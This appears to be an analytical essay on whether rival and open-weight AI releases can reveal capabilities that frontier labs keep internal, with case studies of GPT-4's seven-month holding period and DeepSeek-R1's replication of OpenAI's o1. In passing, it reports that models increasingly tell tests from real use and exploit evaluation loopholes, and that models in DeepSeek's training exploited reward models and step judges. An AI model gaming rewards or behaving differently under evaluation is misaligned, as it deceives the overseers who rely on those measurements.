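# Rival releases and open-weight replication as a check on hidden AI capability

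## What it would mean for rivals to expose a hidden advance

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them and normally use a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to customers. During that time the public has no direct way of knowing what the model can do. A common reassurance is that no company could hide a large advance for long, because several companies work on much the same problems and a competitor would soon release something as good, showing everyone that it was possible.

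Much depends on this reassurance, because formal testing mostly covers what developers choose to release or hand over, and the law has not closed that gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used in development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither text specifies what developers should disclose about their internal models. In the fullest exception so far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report*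 (2026) calls that access unprecedented, but the pilot covered only one month and needed the companies' agreement. The rest of the time, a rival's model may be the best outside evidence of what a leading laboratory could be withholding.

### Open, closed and hidden

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone can download the model, run it and test it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Open-weight models are more useful for exposing an advance because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, alter it or have it refuse whole classes of request.

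Staff use either kind inside the company before it reaches the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use a different definition, which covers any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Their definition suits a regulator concerned with how laboratories use models internally, but Apollo's suits the present question better because it stops applying to a model on the day of release.

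A hidden capability is something a developer's internal model can do that the public does not know it can do. A model can be unreleased without its capabilities being hidden. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, described the models that laboratories keep internal. One of its examples was an OpenAI model with gold-medal performance at the world's leading mathematics competition. OpenAI did not plan to release the model for months, but its result had been reported in the news.

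### Four steps, and where each can fail

To expose a hidden advance, a rival has to reach the same capability and demonstrate it, normally by releasing a model. Outsiders then have to measure what that model can do and infer that the leader can do it too.

A rival may fail to reach the capability because it lacks the computing power, data or right idea. Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data than the closed laboratories. He thinks they probably make up some of the difference by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. They cannot do this with a model that nobody outside its developer can query. Rivals may also not know the idea behind an advance.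 Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing, and wrongly supposed that the other companies already knew. He makes clear that this is gossip, but if it is right, even the leading company misjudged how far ahead it was.

A rival that develops the same capability can still choose not to show it. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's report of an Anthropic employee who said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the employee was right, a second company had matched ChatGPT before its release, and the public did not find out. Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build superintelligence as its only product, would presumably keep every earlier model to itself, however capable.

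Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Also, once two models both score near the maximum on a test, it no longer shows which is better or by how much. Charnock and colleagues suspect that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of research engineering and programming that they would otherwise like developers to report, have this problem.

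The last step, inference, is easy to overlook. If a rival releases a remarkable model and outsiders measure it well, they may conclude that the rival has taken the lead and never ask what the old leader has not released. Or they may not believe the news at all. *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an employee announcing that the company's AI is massively speeding up research, and predicts that much of the audience would dismiss this as hype because they had heard so much of it before. The post is about whistleblowers, but people would doubt a rival's claims for the same reason, at least until they could try the model themselves.

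If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded (an invented figure), a rival will complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Having several rivals improves the odds because only one has to succeed. But it helps less than it would if their chances were independent, because a chip shortage or a trend toward secrecy can stop all of them at once.

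### How long a secret lasts

Three intervals need separate names. The holding time runs from the day a developer has a capability internally to the day it releases a model with it. The release lag runs from the leader's release to the release of a rival or open-weight model that matches it. The catch-up time runs from the day the leader has the capability internally to the day a rival has it internally. For a model that the leader did eventually release,

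time from the leader having the capability to the rival's release = holding time + release lag.

Suppose a leader has a new capability on 1 January and releases it two months later, on 1 March. A rival releases a match on 1 July. That is six months after the leader first had the capability, but a comparison of release dates shows a gap of only four months. Almost every published figure for how far one group of models trails another is based on release dates.

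The same six months can also be split into the catch-up time and the rival's own holding time. If the rival had its model running internally on 1 June, it took five months to catch up and then held the model for one month. Outsiders usually don't know when either developer first had its model running internally.

If the leader instead holds its model until 1 June and nothing else changes, with the rival still working independently and releasing on 1 July, the holding time rises to five months and the release lag falls to one. Someone who looked only at release dates would conclude that rivals were catching up quickly, when the leader had only kept its model secret for longer. A shrinking release lag can therefore result from rivals developing models faster or from the leader waiting longer to release.

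In both versions of the example, the public learned of the advance from the leader, in March or in June, so the rival's release in July exposed nothing. A rival exposes a hidden advance only when it releases first or when the leader never releases at all. If the leader never releases, there is no release lag to measure, and the secret lasts for the catch-up time plus however long the rival waits to release. Estimates for this case have to rely on lags measured on released models, which are probably too short. Before the rival in the example finished its work, it had a chance to use the leader's model and learn from its outputs, and it knew for certain that the advance was possible. A rival trying to match a hidden advance has none of that help. It is hard to say how much longer it would need, and it might need no longer at all if both companies were already following the same idea.

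### A floor and no ceiling

A rival's new release can establish at most a minimum for the leader's capability. Suppose the leader's best public model can complete programming tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and a rival releases a model that can complete eight-hour tasks. If the leader really is ahead, its best internal model can presumably complete eight-hour tasks too, but the public evidence would be the same whether that model's limit was nine hours or ninety.

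That minimum is useful only when it is higher than the one the public already had. The leader's own released model already sets a minimum of four hours, so a rival's model that reaches three and a half adds nothing about what the leader might be hiding. Inferring the leader's capability from a rival's also assumes that one company is ahead in every area, which may not be true. One reader of the forecasting group AI Futures commented that it no longer seemed accurate to call any company the leader, because the companies had specialised and were ahead in different areas. If so, a rival's success in mathematics would be weak evidence about the leader's skill in, say, breaking into computers.

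A lack of rival releases doesn't show how capable the leader's hidden models could be. If no rival releases anything better for a year, the leader may have nothing hidden, the rivals may be stuck, or they may have caught up without saying so. Estimates of the gap between public and internal models therefore come from people with good contacts, not from the public record. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* gives one such guess from 2026: at 80% reliability, the best public models could handle tasks that take a person a bit over an hour, and the best internal models could handle tasks that take a bit under two.

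### Close rivals or closed doors

People who follow the industry are roughly divided over whether this check works. Some think the leading laboratories are so close together that no secret lasts long. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says US frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly account of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He was arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to describe the race as close. AI Futures, which had less at stake, estimated an even smaller gap. Its scenario *AI 2027* had put the fictional leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group later thought the real lead among the top US companies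 was more like zero to two months.

Shlegeris gives the fullest version of the argument. He guesses that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked had a similar median view. The guess covers everything that would help someone make AI go well, including safety practices, so it doesn't measure hidden capability alone. He explains it by competition, since a company that holds back a finished model loses ground to others that release theirs, and companies now tend to release soon after training and testing. He attributes OpenAI's long silences about GPT-4 and its reasoning model o1 to an earlier period when its lead was larger. He says such silences would return if a company's own AI sped up its research and put it solidly ahead, because the company would then feel much less pressure to release.

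The opposing view is that AI development is heading toward that last possibility. In their AI Frontiers essay, Acharya and Delaney argue that as models get better at research, a company has more reason to keep its best one for itself, since selling access would give competitors the same tool. The gap between internal and public models could then widen, and they say some important systems may never be released. Stix and colleagues go further, arguing that if AI systems could expand a research staff of hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions, the revenue from selling licences might look trivial beside the gain from internal use. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to a few cases, such as OpenAI's Voice Engine, which the company finished in late 2022 and did not make public until early 2024.

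Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, written for the news site Axios, cites more than two dozen sources who told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but the sources are numerous and describe two rivals holding back at the same time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that a constant gap in months becomes a growing gap in ability as progress accelerates. A four-month gap is a factor of two in the length of task that models can handle if that length doubles every four months, but a factor of sixteen if it doubles every month.

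The two views can both be true, because the first is mainly about catch-up time and the second about holding time. Three laboratories could be within weeks of one another, each with a model a year ahead of anything on sale, without the public knowing. Close rivals expose each other only if something makes them release, and Shlegeris relies on commercial pressure to do that. The crux is whether that pressure persists, which seems to me much less certain after the Axios report than when he wrote.

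The obvious alternative to inferring a hidden advance from rivals' releases is for developers to disclose it directly. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report at least every 90 days, and sooner after any significant change in how they use their internal models. One of the four items they would prioritize is a broad account of how those models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones. They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such a report, and that a developer could understate what its models can do. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them, but that deterrent depends on someone outside eventually finding out.

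## GPT-4 before its release

GPT-4, which every major developer has long since passed, is the best-documented case of a leading company holding a large advance for months. It finished training in August 2022, according to the system card (a document on a model's risks and how the developer tested for them) in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, so it held GPT-4 for about seven months.

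For most of that time, the public judged OpenAI by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, GPT-4 was already about three months old. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. On the law school admission test, GPT-3.5 reached roughly the 40th percentile and GPT-4 the 88th.

OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 during those months, but most of its exam ability probably existed in August. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a large body of text, then adjust it with human ratings of its answers. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after the second stage on multiple-choice exams and found that the two versions did equally well on average. The second stage mattered more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The unadjusted model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5,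 and the large gain came after the adjustment. Outside testers also found the unadjusted version hard to use.

OpenAI knew some of what was coming even before training ended. Its researchers fitted a formula to the results of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, c is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and a and b are constants estimated from the small models. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula still predicted its final error accurately. A similar method predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. It did not work for everything. On one task where larger models had been doing worse, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Outsiders knew about formulas of this kind from published research,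 but they did not have OpenAI's small-model results or know the size of the GPT-4 run.

### Who knew, and what leaked

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, and eventually engaged more than 50. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education, and used early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. So dozens of people outside the company knew first-hand what GPT-4 could do, some of them for months, but OpenAI had chosen them and their findings reached the public only with the release.

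Business partners also knew about GPT-4 before its release. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, built it into a chat feature for its search engine Bing, and Duolingo and Khan Academy had products based on the model ready to announce on release day. Bill Gates later wrote that OpenAI had shown him its new model in September 2022, and that it correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from a school biology exam.

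The model's existence did leak. At the start of February 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft would soon put GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft opened Bing's chat feature to a limited group of users a week later, and confirmed on 14 March that the feature had run on GPT-4 from the start. Some members of the public had therefore used an early version for five weeks without being officially told what it was. But the name and the rumours gave little idea of how good the model was. Some rumours were wildly exaggerated, and in January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people were begging to be disappointed.

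### What rivals had shown by then

No rival's release in those seven months would have told the public that a model like GPT-4 was possible. The technical report sets its scores beside the best results that anyone outside OpenAI had published:

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside language model | Best outside system, including those tuned for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 | 75.2 |
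| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 65.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

The two outside results on MMLU came from versions of Google's PaLM model. The first was less than one point above GPT-3.5, so it added almost nothing to what people could learn from OpenAI's public model. The second had extra training on tasks with written instructions and raised the minimum by about five points. GPT-4 scored another eleven points higher.

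The gap looks smaller in the last column, and on DROP a specialised system beat GPT-4. Someone who followed the research closely could have guessed from the mathematics result that scores near 90% were possible. But that result came from a system trained and tuned for mathematics, and the strongest outside programming result was built on GPT-3.5. None of these results showed that one general model could do well on all the tests. OpenAI also chose the comparisons, and it had included part of GSM8K's training questions in GPT-4's training data, so the 92% is somewhat inflated. The MMLU gap doesn't have that problem and is large enough to show that GPT-4 was ahead of the other general models.

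### How long rivals took

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 had the highest score for almost a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Epoch counts 352 days because it uses 29 February, the date in the model's version name, which is four days before the release. Adding the holding time to the release lag gives

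about 7 months + about 12 months = about 19 months

from the finished model to the first rival above it. Anyone looking only at release dates would have missed more than a third of that. OpenAI doesn't give the day in August on which training ended, so the true figure lies between about 18 and 19 months.

The 19 months are an upper limit on the catch-up time, because Anthropic must have had Claude 3 Opus internally for some time before releasing it. Epoch's figure also runs to the day another model passed GPT-4, so it would miss a rival that only drew level in late 2023. Estimates from individual tests can be quite different. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Epoch AI measured 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, and 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Those scores would put the release lag at four months, but the test was too hard to separate the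 two models. The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and each measurement has a standard error of about three points.

Open-weight developers took longer. In the summer of 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B was the leading open-weight model, and a retrospective by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, compares it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's older and cheaper model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4. A 2024 Epoch report, as described by Time, put the lag at about 16 months. Including the time OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it, almost two years passed between OpenAI finishing the model and the public being able to download its equal.

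The 16-month lag, like the others, depends on the choice of tests. In the same research, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models ranged from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used a separate benchmark called WeirdML, also found that more than a year passed before Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4's performance, so the long lag wasn't limited to Epoch's tests.

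If OpenAI had never released GPT-4, the public might have waited well over 19 months to see anything as good, because its release in March 2023 let rivals learn from the model and show investors that spending more on training produced better models. But competitors had started on larger models before then, so the release explains only part of their progress.

### Why it took so long, and what has changed

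Computing power is the best-supported explanation, at least for open-weight models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25. The estimate is rough because OpenAI published no figure. Llama 2 70B used about 8.1 × 10^23, roughly 1/26 as much. Meta caught up only with Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. There is no comparable estimate for Claude 3 Opus, and it is unclear how much a lack of computing power held Anthropic back.

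Matching GPT-4 later took far less compute. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in March 2025, used about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in training, a ninth of the estimate for GPT-4. Its ECI score was slightly above that of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of GPT-4's successors. But this reduction applies to a level of capability that many developers already know how to reach. It helps a rival much less in matching a hidden advance, which may again require a training run that few can afford.

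Secrecy about methods was another obstacle for rivals. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Rivals knew that it was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. They didn't know why it was so much better than GPT-3.5, or whether scale was the main reason. It is hard to say how many months this delayed them. The leading closed developers have not become more open since. Epoch's 2026 data has no training-compute figure for most of their models, though it has estimates for many open-weight ones.

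There were also few competitors then, and this has changed the most. In mid-April 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored between 154 and 158 on the ECI. But Epoch AI found that every model to top the index since 2023 came from the United States, so a turn toward secrecy there would affect every company that has recently led.

The race has since become much closer. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was 98 days, held by OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as 17 changes of lead and concludes that competition has become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps.

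That description overstates how often one company overtook another, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 and held it for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 held it for another 98, so the company led for 194 consecutive days. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led in turn from June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November. A company that replaces its own best model reveals more about its own capabilities, but it doesn't provide the independent check that a rival would.

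Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score and recalculates old scores as new results come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with a margin of error many times larger.

Even so, a company that repeated OpenAI's seven-month wait would now find it much harder to stay ahead of its rivals' releases. Suppose OpenAI had released nothing after GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, and its rivals had released the same models as they did. By early May 2026 the best rival model would have been Claude Opus 4.7, about six points above GPT-5 Pro on the ECI, which is close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had a secret model less than six points better than GPT-5 Pro, a rival would have released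 one at least as good by then, but a larger advance would have stayed hidden, as GPT-4 did.

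## How DeepSeek-R1 reproduced OpenAI's o1

Rivals took almost a year to surpass GPT-4 after its release, but only about four months to match OpenAI's next large advance. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering). On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how to train a reasoning model. R1 did as well as the full o1 on a hard mathematics exam.

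OpenAI hid most of o1's method, but it told everyone that the method existed, roughly what it was and how well it worked. R1 is therefore not evidence that a laboratory cannot keep an advance to itself, though it is the natural example to cite for that claim.

### Four months or fourteen

The public first heard of OpenAI's reasoning work through a leak. In November 2023, just after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, named the project as Q\*. Press reports in July 2024 identified Q\* with a later project called Strawberry, which became o1, as three of its researchers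 discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

The length of the delay before R1 depends on where the count starts:

| Start of the count | Date | Time until R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| First press report of Q\* | 22 November 2023 | 14 months |
| End of o1's training (a guess) | June 2024 | about 7 months |
| Release of o1-preview, with scores for the full o1 | 12 September 2024 | 4.3 months (130 days) |
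| Version of the full o1 that DeepSeek compared with R1 | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months (34 days) |

The 14-month figure is very uncertain. It rests on two anonymous sources and on the press having identified Q\* correctly. It is also counted from an early leaked result, which reportedly involved school-level mathematics, far below what o1 could later do. The researchers must have had that result for some time before anyone told a journalist. The June date is an outsider's estimate from *o1* (2024), a commentator's reference page on the model. OpenAI certainly had the full o1 by 12 September, because it published the model's scores that day. So R1 came out at least 4.3 months after OpenAI had o1, and seven months is plausible.

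DeepSeek had a reasoning model well before January. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, it opened a preview called R1-Lite on its chat site and said it performed about as well as o1-preview on difficult mathematics. It did not publish the weights or a paper at that point. About a week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepSeek later measured it at 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview, the version of o1 that customers could use at the time. So within eleven weeks of o1-preview's release, an open-weight model had passed it on that exam. QwQ was still far behind on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 54.5% against o1-preview's 73.3%.

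### What OpenAI told its rivals

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI post that introduced o1, mostly reported results. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% of the answers right at the first attempt, and the full o1 got 74.4%. OpenAI did not offer the full o1 to customers until December. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the models available to customers performed somewhere between GPT-4o and the best published scores. The full o1 therefore went unreleased for three months, although its existence and scores were public.

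OpenAI also outlined where the improvement came from. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good attempts and so makes similar ones more likely. Two charts showed accuracy on the AIME rising as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the finished model spent longer thinking. The post included several complete chains of thought from o1-preview, so anyone could see how the model broke problems into small steps, caught its own mistakes and started again when an approach failed.

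OpenAI withheld nearly everything else a competitor would want to know, including the algorithm, the training problems, the reward rule and the amount of computing power. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor chains that had not been trained to look presentable, did not want to show users unfiltered ones, and wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

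These hints narrowed the possible explanations of how o1 worked but didn't settle the question. Within minutes of the news reaching a forum for people who work on computer-checked proofs, Jason Rute wrote that the approach resembled known methods for proving theorems, which combine search with reinforcement learning (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, 2024). DeepSeek's experience suggests that he was right about reinforcement learning but that search was unnecessary.

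### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which it posted with the weights and later expanded. It also published a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet adjusted to answer questions. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its training text ran to July 2024, so DeepSeek was probably already preparing this model when OpenAI announced o1.

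DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Developers usually start by training a model to imitate worked solutions written by people, but DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find. It gave the model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.

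A program then scored the answers by simple rules. It checked the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known one, and it ran the code for a programming problem on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer in the right places. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sensible. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such judges.

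The algorithm that turns these scores into changes to the model is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer only with the others to the same question. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. (If all four have the right format, that reward is the same for each and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4], or about 0.433. The advantages are then

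correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the first answer and all the reasoning that led to it more likely, and makes the other three less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each of those would have received only +0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can therefore work only on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

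For each answer, the full objective is to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here ρ is the updated model's probability of writing the answer, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function stops the objective from rewarding changes in ρ beyond a limit set by ε, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that distance. DeepSeek made the penalty small and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

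The run lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, in January 2025, reported 71.0%.) The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. The model went back over its work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

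GRPO mattered less than the discovery that rewarding correct final answers was enough, provided that the base model was good enough. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a test on a smaller model in which PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO saved computing power and effort, but a rival with more of both could probably have managed without it.

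DeepSeek also tried two more complicated ideas that OpenAI's post had left open. One was to reward each step of the reasoning separately, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge. The other was tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to look ahead in the board game Go. But there are far more ways to continue a piece of text than a game of Go, and DeepSeek could not train a model to guide the search well enough.

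### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but did poorly at general writing. Its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, called cold-start data. To make them, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Second, DeepSeek ran another round of reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Third, it used the improved model to generate many more solutions, kept the good ones and fine-tuned on them together with material on writing and other general tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning combined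 rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

Guo and colleagues report the model's scores after each training stage. On the AIME, its score fell to 59.0% after training on the cold-start data, then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%. That is less than two points above R1-Zero, so R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on this exam. The later stages improved other scores much more. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 87.6%.

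### How close R1 came

R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. Each AIME paper has 15 questions, so the difference is about a tenth of a question per paper. DeepSeek took o1's score from OpenAI's own reports because the model was difficult to use from mainland China.

The exam also took place before July 2024, so some of its questions may have been in V3-Base's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but says this would miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a fairer comparison because nobody took it until after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 scored 80%.

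R1 roughly matched o1 on competitive programming but scored lower on several other tests. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, it scored 53.3% to o1's 61.7%. The largest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. That gap is little evidence of weaker reasoning, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code adds few facts to a model.

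R1 compared less well with o1 on a benchmark that DeepSeek had no part in choosing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* measured models on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that each require working code. R1 was the first capable open-weight reasoning model on these tasks, but it did not catch up with OpenAI's. An improved R1 from May 2025 still fell short of o1, as did every other open-weight model 11 months after o1-preview's release. The post acknowledges that its evidence is thin, but the result fits DeepSeek's own explanation of R1's weaknesses. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering problems because they take a long time to check automatically, and R1 had matched o1 most closely on problems whose answers were quick and easy to check.

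R1 also didn't raise the lower bound on OpenAI's internal capability, because OpenAI had already announced o3, which scored considerably higher than o1, in December 2024, a month before R1's release. R1 did give the public an explanation of how such a model could work. Anyone could now read its raw chains of thought and a detailed recipe, while OpenAI had withheld the equivalents for o1. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI has never published its full method, so it is unclear how much else the two recipes share.

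### What the $294,000 bought

CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that DeepSeek first published its figure for R1's training cost in September 2025. The $294,000 covers 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 each: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for making the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. DeepSeek ran 512 chips at once, so R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. Together, the final runs took less than two weeks of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1.

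The largest cost that the $294,000 leaves out is the base model, V3. DeepSeek estimated that V3 took about 2.8 million hours on the same chips, or $5.6 million at the same rental rate, which is 19 times the cost of adding the reasoning. The $294,000 also leaves out salaries, earlier trials on a model with 30 billion parameters, and the approaches that failed. A company that already had a model like V3 and knew what to do could probably have built R1 for that money, but someone starting from nothing could not have.

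A shortage of computing power had probably slowed developers trying to match GPT-4. But o1's advance was likely to spread quickly once people knew about it, because any developer with a strong base model had enough computing power for the extra training.

Much smaller groups soon repeated parts of DeepSeek's work. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a three-billion-parameter model to play a number game for about $30 in computing costs. The model began to test and correct its own attempts, as R1-Zero had. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, started a project to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that almost all reinforcement learning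 on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

These projects show that the basic recipe works outside DeepSeek, at least on narrow tasks, but not that a small group could have matched o1 or found the recipe itself. They also started from base models that larger companies had paid for.

### Whether DeepSeek needed o1

Unless DeepSeek would have been heading for the same result without o1's release, R1 is not evidence that rivals would have exposed o1 if OpenAI had kept it secret.

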